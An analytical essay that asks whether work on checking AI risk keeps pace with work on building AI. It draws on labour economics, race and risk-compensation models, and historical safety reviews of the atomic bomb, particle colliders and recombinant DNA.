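Building AI does well on all three, because the market is huge, one improvement reaches every user, and an employer can see whether a model has become better. Checking also spreads easily, since any developer can copy a good safety test, but the test's inventor can't charge everyone it protects. Her success is also very hard to measure, because it consists of preventing accidents.

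Murphy and his co-authors drew a different contrast, between entrepreneurs, who create wealth, and *rent seekers*, who get rich by taking a larger share of existing wealth. In their model, society rewards entrepreneurs too little because competitors copy their best techniques without paying. Checkers are therefore not special in creating value they can't capture, since many builders do too. But builders of a dangerous technology also impose an external cost, and the case for moving talent from building to checking depends on how large that cost is.

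The evidence in the paper is weaker than the theory. Murphy and colleagues used the share of college students enrolled in engineering as a stand-in for entrepreneurship, and the share in law as a stand-in for rent seeking. Across 91 countries, an engineering share ten percentage points higher was associated with growth about 0.5 points a year faster between 1970 and 1985. A law share ten points higher was associated with growth 0.3 points slower, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. When they controlled for investment, schooling, government spending and coups, neither estimate was statistically significant in the full sample. In the 55 countries with more than 10,000 students, the negative estimate for law was significant and the positive estimate for engineering was nearly significant. Countries with many engineers also invested more and sent more children to school,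 so engineering may not have caused their faster growth.

The claim that applies to AI is that talented people follow private rewards, which may differ from the benefits to society. This is compatible with Sinick's premise, because rewards include more than money. If the prestige and satisfaction of checking AI were worth as much to talented people as the pay for building it, they would go into checking.

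### What a boom does to the checkers

Finance already has many checkers. Financial regulation makes up more than a third of all US regulation of business, measured by spending or by staff, although finance contributes less than a tenth of GDP. Yet many commentators doubt that this regulation works well, and a common complaint is that regulators are less able than bankers. In *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, Bond and Glode (2014) propose that regulators' love of their work causes their lower ability relative to bankers.

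The model has skilled and less skilled workers, who can become bankers or regulators. A banker succeeds when a project pays off, and a regulator succeeds when she finds out whether a banker has misbehaved. Skill helps equally in both jobs. In the numerical example, a skilled worker succeeds two times in three and a less skilled worker one time in three. A successful project earns the bank 300, and competition forces banks to pay workers what they bring in. Everyone values being a regulator at 50 more than being a banker, after allowing for what a banker can expect to gain by cheating, so a regulatory agency can offer 50 less than a bank.

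The last two rows of this table extend the example to an agency that spends 1,000 on salaries, before and after a boom that doubles what a successful project earns.

| | Skilled worker | Less skilled worker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in either job | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Pay at a bank | 200 | 100 |
| Lowest pay a regulator accepts | 150 | 50 |
| Successful investigations per 1,000 spent | 4.4 | 6.7 |
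| The same after the boom | 1.9 | 2.2 |

A skilled regulator costs three times as much as a less skilled one but finds out only twice as much, so the agency hires skilled workers only if it has money left after hiring all the less skilled ones available. As Bond and Glode put it, "the job that people intrinsically enjoy more ends up with worse workers". A larger budget buys more regulators but does not remove the difference in skill. The difference is not wasteful in itself, because with the budget fixed, no other allocation of workers would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. The model does not address whether the budget is large enough.

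When banking booms, the best regulators are the first to leave. The agency can afford fewer people, and those it keeps are on average no more skilled than before, and often less so. They also have more bankers to watch, so misbehaviour increases. This effect can reinforce itself, because once cheating is less likely to be caught, banking becomes still more attractive and the agency has to pay its remaining staff more. Two countries with equal regulatory budgets could therefore have very different amounts of misbehaviour.

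The table also shows how hard it is for checking to keep up with a boom. Before the boom, a budget of 1,000 buys 6.7 successful investigations by less skilled regulators. After it, their pay at a bank has doubled from 100 to 200, but the lowest pay they accept as regulators has tripled from 50 to 150, because they still value the satisfaction of the job at only 50. Doubling the agency's budget would buy just 4.4 successful investigations, and getting back to 6.7 would take three times the original budget. If the boom also made regulation so respected that they valued the satisfaction at 100, doubling the budget would be enough. Prominence would then have the effect Sinick expected, but only if it raises the appeal of checking as fast as the boom raises the pay for building.

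*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses a large sample of public CVs to trace the careers of US banking regulators. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2015), reports clear evidence that more workers enter banking regulation when the economy is doing badly. This fits the model, in which regulators are easiest to hire when banks pay less. But entry may also rise because governments expand regulation after a crisis, and the number of entrants does not measure their skill.

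Bond and Glode expect their results to hold wherever checkers and builders need broadly the same abilities, and they name offshore oil as an example. AI seems a good fit, since examining a model and improving one both take people who understand machine learning. Some of the model's other assumptions fit less well:

- The agency's budget does not depend on the banks' profits. Frontier developers employ checkers of their own, so a boom can pay for more checking, although the company then decides what the checkers do.
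- Two less skilled workers can replace a skilled one. If only an exceptional researcher can spot a subtle danger, hiring two average ones instead is no bargain.
- More people would enjoy regulating than there are posts. If few people care about AI risk, an employer has to pay the last recruit as much as a builder or more, and the result can reverse.

Bond and Glode examined the case where talented people care about how much they achieve, and not just about having a worthy job. This motive does less to draw them into regulation than one might expect. Suppose each regulator also values every successful investigation at 100. A skilled worker then accepts pay of about 83 and a less skilled one about 17, so the skilled worker costs five times as much instead of three. The result can change only if regulators value a successful investigation at more than banks earn from a successful project. Some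 people working on preventing human extinction may well feel that strongly, but in a theory of the whole field, we can't assume that most recruits do.

In the same study, if regulation teaches valuable skills, less skilled young people start there, and those who become good at it move to banks in mid-career. About a third of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission leave for the private sector, and those who leave tend to be the tougher ones. Forbidding such moves would keep experienced regulators in their posts, but fewer young people would then accept low pay to start in regulation. People may also move the other way, since those who have grown rich in banking can afford to finish their careers in a job they find more worthwhile. Similarly, the best young AI safety researchers at a nonprofit may leave to build AI, and wealthy builders may later return to safety work.

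### Working for less, and standing out

There is evidence that people accept lower pay for work they value. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern asked biologists finishing postdoctoral posts about all the job offers they had received, then compared the offers made to the same person. Employers that let researchers follow their own interests and publish offered markedly less money. This difference did not appear when he compared salaries across scientists, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom.

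Stern's finding is the best support for Sinick's second step, that people enjoy working on important problems, although his biologists accepted lower pay for the freedom to do science, which need not be important to anyone else. A capability researcher at a company that publishes its work has that freedom too. Stern's effect draws researchers to risk checking only if they find it more rewarding than building, and the programmers who avoid writing unit tests suggest that many do not. Lower pay also means a given grant can fund more checkers, but it does not by itself lead anyone to provide the grant.

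Sinick's other point was that some researchers prefer to stand out in a small field. With few rivals, an early entrant can write the first paper on a problem, name it and train the people who come later. Murphy and colleagues' example of an athlete points the other way, because being the best volleyball player is worth little when few people watch volleyball. A small field's ability to attract talent therefore also depends on how prominent it is to outsiders. The attraction fades as more people join, and by the time the field employs a tenth of all AI researchers, nobody can stand out merely by being in it. The preference for small fields can therefore explain how a field gets started, but not why its share would keep rising.

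### What it takes to change field

A researcher who has decided that AI risk matters more than her current work still has to become good at it. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers measured how much it takes to change a scientist's direction, using grants that the US National Institutes of Health offers for research on particular subjects. The further a subject was from a scientist's previous work, the less likely she was to apply, and even a small change of direction took a substantial amount of money. The targeted grants also attracted more productive scientists, a benefit that may more than make up for the cost.

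In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues analysed millions of papers and patents and found that the further people moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. They measured how far people had moved by comparing the journals each new paper cited with those its authors had cited before. The penalty appeared in nearly every field, at every career stage and in patents as well as papers, and it has grown over the past five decades.

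The Covid-19 pandemic is the closest thing to a full-strength test of Sinick's premise. Because the danger was obvious and everyone knew about it, researchers from many fields switched to studying it within months. But the penalty applied here too, and those who moved further from their earlier work produced Covid-19 research with less impact. Conditions were also more favorable than they might be for a future AI catastrophe, because the threat was visible, it affected researchers personally, and virology and epidemiology were already established disciplines.

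Citations measure how useful other researchers found a paper, which is an imperfect guide to how much danger it removed. Switching from AI capability research to AI safety may also be a small change, since both use the same tools. Even so, the two studies imply a delay between recognising a problem and working on it well. Suppose a researcher who changes field starts at half her normal productivity and climbs steadily back to full over four years. She gets four normal years of work done if she moves five years before a dangerous system arrives, but only one and a quarter if she moves two years before. The warning is 60% shorter, but she does 69% less work. This leaves out the time needed to find her a salary and a supervisor. A head count taken just before the danger arrives could therefore overstate how much the field can do, because many of its researchers would still be learning.

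### Companies in a race

Most builders and many checkers work for companies, and a company that wants to be careful has to think about its rivals. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this problem, in which several teams race to build advanced AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins with a safe AI, 1 − *m* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *m* measures how much the teams hate losing to each other.

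Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by *a*. To overtake, the second team has to choose a safety level just below *s* − *a*, and that is then its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *m*) × *s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* − *a* ≤ (1 − *m*) × *s*, which means *s* ≤ *a*/*m*.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and teams consider losing as bad as a disaster (*m* = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 20%. If they consider losing half as bad as a disaster (*m* = 0.5), it can maintain 40%, and if *m* is 0.2 or less, it can be completely safe. More competitors usually make the lead smaller. If each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the next is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so at *m* = 1 the average safety level drops from 33% to 17%.

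"Racing to the Precipice" also found that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's abilities and their own. This challenges the expectation that openness makes AI safer, though the result concerns only information about who is ahead. Information about how dangerous the technology is would have a different effect, because it could convince every team that they have less to gain by winning carelessly.

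All the teams in this model know that carelessness can kill them. The participant in the 2013 thread who expected people to be more careful because they would die too was right about the motive, but a team may still improve its own prospects by cutting corners when the alternative is to let a hated rival win. Outside safety research can help even in a race. Extending the model slightly, suppose such research halves the skill advantage that a team gives up for a given amount of safety. The leader can then have twice the safety with the same lead. In a race, the most valuable checking may be the kind that lets teams be careful while giving up less of their advantage.

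### When safety work leads to more danger

In the racing model, a team can't respond by building something more dangerous when safety becomes easier to achieve. Philip Trammell's work with Aschenbrenner gave a planner that choice, and Trammell has also studied what a single developer would do with it. When something becomes safer, people may use it more dangerously, which economists call *risk compensation*. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out the improvements in car safety by driving more recklessly. Many later studies of other cases found little or no such effect, though racing drivers in the American NASCAR series seem to show a strong one.

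In Trammell's model people outside the company do an amount *w* of safety work, and the company then chooses how much capability *C* to deploy. The chance of surviving is e^(−*C*/*w*), so more capability is more dangerous and safety work reduces the danger. The company values survival with the system at *C* + *v*, where *v* is how good life would be without it, and it values a catastrophe at zero. It chooses *C* to make

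(*C* + *v*) × e^(−*C*/*w*)

as large as possible. The answer is *C* = *w* − *v*, or nothing at all if *w* is less than *v*. In the table, *v* is 1. The right-hand half adds a limit: beyond 3 units, further capability is of no use to the company.

| Safety work | Capability, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
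| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 20 | 19 | 39% | 3 | 86% |

Without a limit, every addition to safety work beyond the first unit makes a catastrophe more likely. The company still has good reason to prefer each new situation to the last, because it gets a much better product for a little more danger. Aeroplanes show how this can happen. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first machines, almost nobody would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements made flying popular and so led to more accidents. But the gain from flying recklessly is limited, and once planes were in wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer. The right-hand half of the table shows the same pattern.

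The effect on AI therefore depends on how much developers are holding back. If safety worries are stopping them from deploying far more valuable systems, a safety advance may lead them to deploy those systems. If they are already going as fast as they can, safety work only makes things safer. A commenter raised this second possibility as an objection to Trammell, who agreed that developers were not showing much restraint at the time. He thought that could change when they were able to build something that offers utopia if it works and disaster if it fails. He mentioned one possible existing case, training language models on human ratings of their answers, which makes the models more reliable and may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

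Outside safety work can also replace work that the company would have done itself. The total number of checkers would then rise by less than the number of people who took up checking outside the company.

Both effects vary with the kind of risk checking. A test that reveals an unexpected danger makes a company more cautious, if it responds at all, while a technique that removes a danger encourages it to go further. Trammell advises people who want to reduce risk to look for work that improves the safety of systems companies would deploy anyway, to tell developers when they underestimate a risk, and to support rules that cap capability. His formula is only an example, and he did not claim to know how strong the effect is for AI. But it shows that the checking ratio and the chance of catastrophe can rise together.

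### Work that many people cannot share

Even if many capable people take up safety work, and companies do not offset what they achieve, the work still has to be finished in time. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that safety work is harder to divide among many people than capability work. By safety he mainly meant a mathematical theory of how an AI system could keep its goals while improving itself, and a way to give it the right goals to start with. He expected such a theory to need a long series of insights, each building on the one before. He thought dangerous AI could come from many people combining pieces that happened to work, helped by ever more computing power.

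Growth that adds people to both sides therefore favours the builders. In an invented example, a safety project takes 20 years of work, 10 of which must be done in sequence. A capability project takes 100 years, only 5 of which must be done in sequence. Any number of people can split the rest of either project equally.

| People on each project | Safety takes | Capability takes | Finished first |
|---|---|---|---|
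| 10 | 11 years | 14.5 years | safety |
| 100 | 10.1 years | 5.95 years | capability |

Checkers make up half of the workforce in both rows, but safety work finishes before capability work only in the first. Raising the number of checkers to 1,000 would not change the second result, because their project would still take just over ten years. Safety work would finish first only if it started earlier or capability work slowed down. If Yudkowsky was right, hours of checking are not interchangeable, and a few people working early can be worth more than many working late. This would be a serious problem for Sinick's argument, which relies on effort growing as the danger becomes better known.

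Yudkowsky drew a wider conclusion, that slower economic growth might be good news for the future because it leaves more time to think. He presented this as a question and added that trying to slow the economy would be a poor use of anyone's effort. Several people disagreed with him:

- Peer review and similar institutions already let many people share work that seems to need a single line of thought, and mathematicians have explored new areas quickly with their help.
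- Safety research was so small that even a little extra money or talent could make a large difference, while industries such as computer chips had already used up the easy gains.
- A richer world might be less bitter and more cooperative, which could matter a great deal when somebody has to decide whether to switch on a dangerous system.

Paul Christiano made the most thorough reply. He argued that growth speeds up nearly everything people are trying to do, including education, science and better government, more than it speeds up wars, accidents and ageing. If people are mostly trying to do good things, faster growth should leave the world better prepared for AI. He also doubted that adding people makes a problem harder to understand in time. Nobody would expect a larger team of engineers to understand a dam less well before building it just because one of them might find a crude way to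 build it sooner. And he thought Yudkowsky's conclusion needed so many separate assumptions that the chance of all of them holding was below 1%.

Yudkowsky answered that almost anything looks unlikely if broken into enough steps, even events that have already happened. He thought the argument needed only two steps: that growth brings more people into both safety and capability work, and that the case for safety work being easier to divide among people is weaker than the case for the opposite. He put the odds at between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 that the main safety problems depend on insights that must come in sequence. Wei Dai, who had also thought it obvious that faster growth was bad for safety, began to question this view during the debate but did not abandon it.

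Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed partly because they expected different futures. Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to improve itself very rapidly, so that whatever theory existed at that moment would decide the outcome. Christiano thought this unlikely, and expected many ordinary things, such as how well institutions work and whether countries are at war, to influence how people handle AI. If Christiano is right, much of the useful safety work consists of testing and correcting one system after another, and many people can share it. The invented project, with its ten years of steps that must be done in order, would then describe the work poorly, and people who join late could still do a great deal of good.

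## Past safety reviews of dangerous science and technology

Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about future safety work on AI. A few times in the past, scientists have had to work out whether their own research could cause a global disaster. Sinick's claim rests on one of these cases, when Manhattan Project physicists asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The case is poor evidence for a rising trend if those physicists checked more than he thought, or if later scientists checked less.

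### Igniting the atmosphere

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy nuclei, but for an instant it is also hot enough to make light nuclei fuse, which releases more energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, so if a bomb made some nitrogen nuclei fuse and their energy made neighbouring nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone.

The physicist Edward Teller raised this possibility in 1942, at a small meeting on bomb design in Berkeley, California. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists eight people at the July meeting, including Teller, Emil Konopinski and Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical division. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which Bethe told the story. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to tell his superior,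 Arthur Compton, in person. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction extremely unlikely. At Los Alamos, Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski, whose calculations Bethe considered much better than his own.

By the first test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, the physicists regarded the question as closed. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the explosion would destroy the world, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). Bethe told Horgan that he never thought about the atmosphere during the test. He worried that a component he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

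The best-known written analysis is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test. (The Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences, lists it under April 1946, nine months after the test.) Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) instead places the published findings about six months before the test, which would make them a safety review in the usual sense. Bethe remembered "one or two" papers, so there may have been an earlier one that has not survived. Either way, the calculations that mattered for the decision were done before the test.

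Burning air can keep burning only if fusion heats it faster than it cools, so LA-602 compares the energy gained with the energy lost. Hot electrons cool the air quickly by giving off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists assumed that the rate was about the highest that seemed possible and that all the energy stayed where the reaction produced it. Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times the gains. That is about 100,000 times hotter than the air around an atomic bomb, which Bethe (1946) put at about a million degrees in a public article that March.

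Konopinski and his co-authors concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they also left open a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and that they called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. Bethe was more confident in public. He wrote that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins", but insisted on a fresh examination before anyone tested an improved design.

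There was more double-checking than Sinick knew of. Bethe examined Teller's idea, and Konopinski then examined it in more depth. People in Washington kept asking Los Alamos about it because somebody had mentioned it in an official document. Thirty years later, the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the fear in a 1975 article. Batzel (1975) sent a response, *LLL Comments on "The Ultimate Catastrophe"*, from the Livermore weapons laboratory to the government's energy research agency.

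However, all the checkers before Trinity also worked on the bomb. LA-602 stayed classified until 1973, as Philip Ball writes in Nautilus, so for 27 years outsiders could not check it for mistakes. Talented weapons physicists did make serious mistakes. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test. The designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

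### How much risk Compton would accept

The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints part of Buck's account. Horgan's article changes the three-in-a-million figure to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

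Bethe rejected the story, writing in 1976 that ignition was "simply impossible" and that nobody had ever calculated such a probability. But Time quotes him telling a Senate committee after the war that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". When Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked him about the story through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up.

Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce a figure like three in a million, and LA-602 contains nothing from which to derive one. He still thought Compton had probably given the figure, since Compton never corrected Buck's article. Ball is more doubtful, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place.

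The number is therefore weak evidence of the real danger, and only slightly better evidence of what Compton would accept. Bethe's explanation of the mix-up is more informative. He told Horgan that the question still haunted Compton because he had never seen Bethe's calculations, let alone Konopinski's. If that is right, the checking was good, but its results did not reach a senior leader who took the danger seriously.

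### The Brookhaven collider

Particle colliders smash atomic nuclei or protons together at close to the speed of light. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a collision could tip empty space into a more stable state, which would destroy the Earth and eventually everything else. Their answer, now called the *cosmic ray argument*, was that fast particles from space have been colliding for billions of years, often at higher energies than any machine can reach, without destroying the universe.

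The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York, set off a much more public debate. Johnson's 2009 law review article, *The Black Hole Case*, describes how it started. In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter asking whether RHIC might create black holes. Frank Wilczek, a physicist then at Princeton, replied that it would not, but mentioned that it might produce *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of a different kind of matter. In the worst case, a strangelet would convert every nucleus it touched into the same kind of matter, until the Earth became a dense ball about a hundred metres across. Wilczek called this implausible, but newspapers reported it. Before the end of the month, the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to write a review.

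They finished on 28 September, about two months later. They argued that theory firmly excluded a strangelet disaster, and that the Moon's survival under billions of years of cosmic rays also ruled it out. Three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reached the same conclusion in a separate paper. The three had some stake in the answer, because CERN was planning a similar experiment.

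Both groups made elementary mistakes about risk, which Kent noticed. The CERN theorists calculated that the chance of a quick catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and concluded that it was safe to run the machine for 500 million years. But 500 million years contain 50 million periods of ten years, and

50 million × 2/100 million = 1,

so their limit would allow one expected catastrophe in that time. The Brookhaven reviewers gave several limits for the ten years, depending on their assumptions. One was about 1 in 10,000, which they described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone equals 600,000 expected deaths.

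These were upper limits, and the true risk could have been far smaller or zero. Kent accepted that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments convincing. After his criticism, the Brookhaven reviewers recalculated and lowered the 1-in-10,000 limit to 1 in 100,000. They also removed the reassuring phrases and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent was more troubled that, as he understood it, the US government had approved the experiments partly because of the original version. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the uncorrected paper.

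A subtler flaw remained until 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see an intact Earth even if such disasters were common. Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with evidence about when planets formed, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year.

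### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up in 2008. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, follows the safety case through a series of changes:

- In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole.
- In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC could.
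- In 2003 a CERN group concluded that any such black holes would be harmless because they would evaporate almost at once, by a process called Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed.
- In 2004 a respected theorist questioned whether Hawking radiation exists.
- In 2008 Steven Giddings and CERN's Michelangelo Mangano published a new argument that did not depend on it alone.

The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga then argued that a disaster was still possible. Giddings and Mangano answered some of his points but not all. In 2010 John Ellis, a leading CERN theorist who had worked on one of the safety reports, told a magazine that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". He added that the community had a right to expect CERN to show that its safety arguments were valid.

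Johnson thinks this sequence may be evidence that the researchers started with their conclusion. A more charitable explanation is that physicists had good general reasons to expect safety and repaired the details as critics found gaps. Ellis's remark is consistent with both explanations. Either way, CERN replaced its argument twice and seems never to have considered changing the plan.

Independent reviewers for CERN's collider were hard to find because about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN. Anyone qualified to judge its safety was likely to want it switched on, or to have friends who did.

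### Inquiry or public relations

The 2013 reply that saw signs of the opposite trend quoted a comparison Yudkowsky had made in 2008. He described LA-602 as the work of people curious whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and the RHIC review as a work of public relations. The person replying admitted that two cases were not much evidence, but said he would not be surprised if scientists had become more likely to avoid serious analysis of risks from their own research, for instance because they worried more about funding.

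Yudkowsky's explanation was that a scientist who admits to any uncertain danger today puts a whole field's funding at risk. He suggested that an honest review would have to be written for other scientists and kept secret from the public for fifty years. Some readers disagreed about the cause. One argued that the bomb physicists could mention remaining doubts because the army was going to pay for their project anyway.

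Yudkowsky's judgement of the RHIC review has a good deal of support. In 2000 Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist and former head of the Pugwash movement against nuclear weapons, wrote that most of the colleagues he had talked to about RHIC cared more about the public effect of their words than about complete objectivity. The first RHIC review also differs in tone from LA-602. It called a 1-in-10,000 limit comfortable, while LA-602 ends with a call for more work.

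His contrast still makes LA-602 look better than it should. LA-602 was written after several atomic explosions had left the atmosphere intact. It concerned a decision already taken, and its readers were not going to stop anything, so candour carried little risk. The RHIC reviewers wrote before their machine started, when a careless sentence had a real chance of delaying it. Secrecy also kept critics away from LA-602, whereas Kent was able to get the RHIC paper corrected because it had been put online. Hut and Rees's 1983 paper complicates the story of decline, because no newspaper scare prompted it.

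Sinick's reading fits the evidence better on the amount of checking. Bethe, Konopinski and perhaps a few others looked hard at the problem before the Trinity test. Between 1999 and 2005, at least a dozen people published serious analyses of RHIC's safety, including seven official or semi-official reviewers and critics such as Kent, Calogero, Tegmark, Bostrom and the American judge Richard Posner. Posner concluded that the machine was probably not worth the risk. Much of the extra work came from outsiders after the decision, and it changed the papers but not what Brookhaven did. The hours of checking can rise while official reviews become less frank, so Sinick and Yudkowsky may both have been right about the part they were looking at. Nobody has counted the hours of checking in either case or compared them with the hours spent on building.

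The person replying also criticised a review of AI itself. In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on long-term AI futures, which met at Asilomar in California. The person replying found it disappointing and saw it, like the RHIC review, as a public relations exercise with its conclusion fixed in advance and no serious risk analysis. The complaint about analysis is fair, because the panel expressed scepticism about a rapid explosion of machine intelligence and about humans losing control on a large scale but published no calculations to justify this. The charge about the panel's motives is mostly a guess, and the panel also recommended research on verifying how complex AI systems behave, which a body interested only in calming the public might have left out.

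### When the safety argument itself is wrong

Suppose a careful review puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and his co-authors, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explain why a reader should usually believe in a higher number. The reviewers have estimated the risk on the assumption that their argument is sound, and it may not be. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the argument is sound. Then

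P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The reviewers supply only P(*X* | *A*), the risk if their argument is sound. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does, the second half of the formula is one in a million. That is a thousand times the stated risk, so the stated risk hardly affects the total.

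An independent check can reduce this second part. Suppose each check catches 99% of the remaining flaws, and the reviewers can repair whatever it finds without changing their estimate of one in a billion. The last column multiplies the total by the 6.5 billion people alive in 2008.

| Independent checks | Chance that a flaw remains | Total risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million | 6,500 |
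| One | 1 in 100,000 | about 1.1 in 100 million | 72 |
| Two | 1 in 10 million | about 1.1 in a billion | 7 |

The first check prevents about 6,400 expected deaths, and the second about 64. At $10 million a life, the first would be worth roughly $64 billion, so a society that skipped it to save a few physicists' salaries would have a badly under-supplied kind of risk checking. The benefit depends on the checks being independent. A second team that starts from the same theory and makes the same assumptions will tend to miss the same flaws. Four engineering reviews of the LHC's magnets between 1998 and 2002 overlooked a simple imbalance of forces, and in 2007 a magnet unit exploded during a test. (Nobody thought this could endanger the planet.)

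Is 1 in 1,000 a reasonable guess for the chance of a flaw? Ord and colleagues offer some rough evidence. A statistical study of medical journals suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get the dose of a drug wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, although lives depend on it. The CERN theorists' argument about RHIC had around 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives

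30 × 1/10,000 = 0.3%.

The other probability, the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate. If it were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the first check would be worth about $64 million instead of $64 billion. Ord and his co-authors say people have very little idea what value to use for the LHC, and they think anyone who assumes a tiny one should have to justify it. For example, to keep expected deaths below 1,000 when the argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%.

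I find their formula convincing but their choice of numbers less so. A mistake in a proof of safety does not make the danger real. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real flaw in the RHIC argument, and their corrected upper bound on the risk was lower than the original. General experience is also some evidence of safety, since physicists had seen many high-energy collisions and no sign of a runaway process. Still, nobody should treat a stated risk of one in a billion as the literal chance of disaster, and adding a second, independent argument is an easy way to make the number more believable.

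Giddings and Mangano's 2008 paper is a good example of a safety review that does not rely on a single argument, since a disaster would require all three of its arguments to fail. They first argued that small black holes decay. If that were wrong, a stable black hole would probably keep its electric charge, and those created by cosmic rays would get stuck in the Earth, which has survived them. If that were wrong too, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this structure but still wanted other people to repeat the calculations and a "red team" to argue for the danger.

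### When scientists knew in advance

Sinick expected more people to check a risk as it became prominent. The physicists at Los Alamos worked in secret, and the collider reviews followed a newspaper scare, so neither case clearly shows what happens when a danger becomes prominent among the people who could do something about it. Recombinant DNA is a better test. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a cancer-causing virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes what followed. Colleagues persuaded Berg to stop. The US National Academy of Sciences formed a committee led by Berg, which in 1974 called for a moratorium on some kinds of experiment. Biologists observed the moratorium, including those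 who disagreed with it.

In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, where the AI panel later chose to meet. They agreed to let most experiments resume under strict rules and to forbid the most dangerous ones, and the US National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of funding. The participants had much less basis for judging the risk than the physicists, because they had no theory to predict how a modified bacterium would behave. Berg later said the committee had probably expected little or no danger, but nobody could say the risk was zero. Over the following decades the experiments proved mostly safe and regulators relaxed the rules.

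Asilomar is the best historical support for Sinick's view. The scientists developing the technology checked its risks themselves, acted early, and made a real sacrifice to do so. It helped that they were a small community with one dominant funder, and that a delay of some months did not ruin anyone. A company in the kind of race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled would lose much more by pausing.

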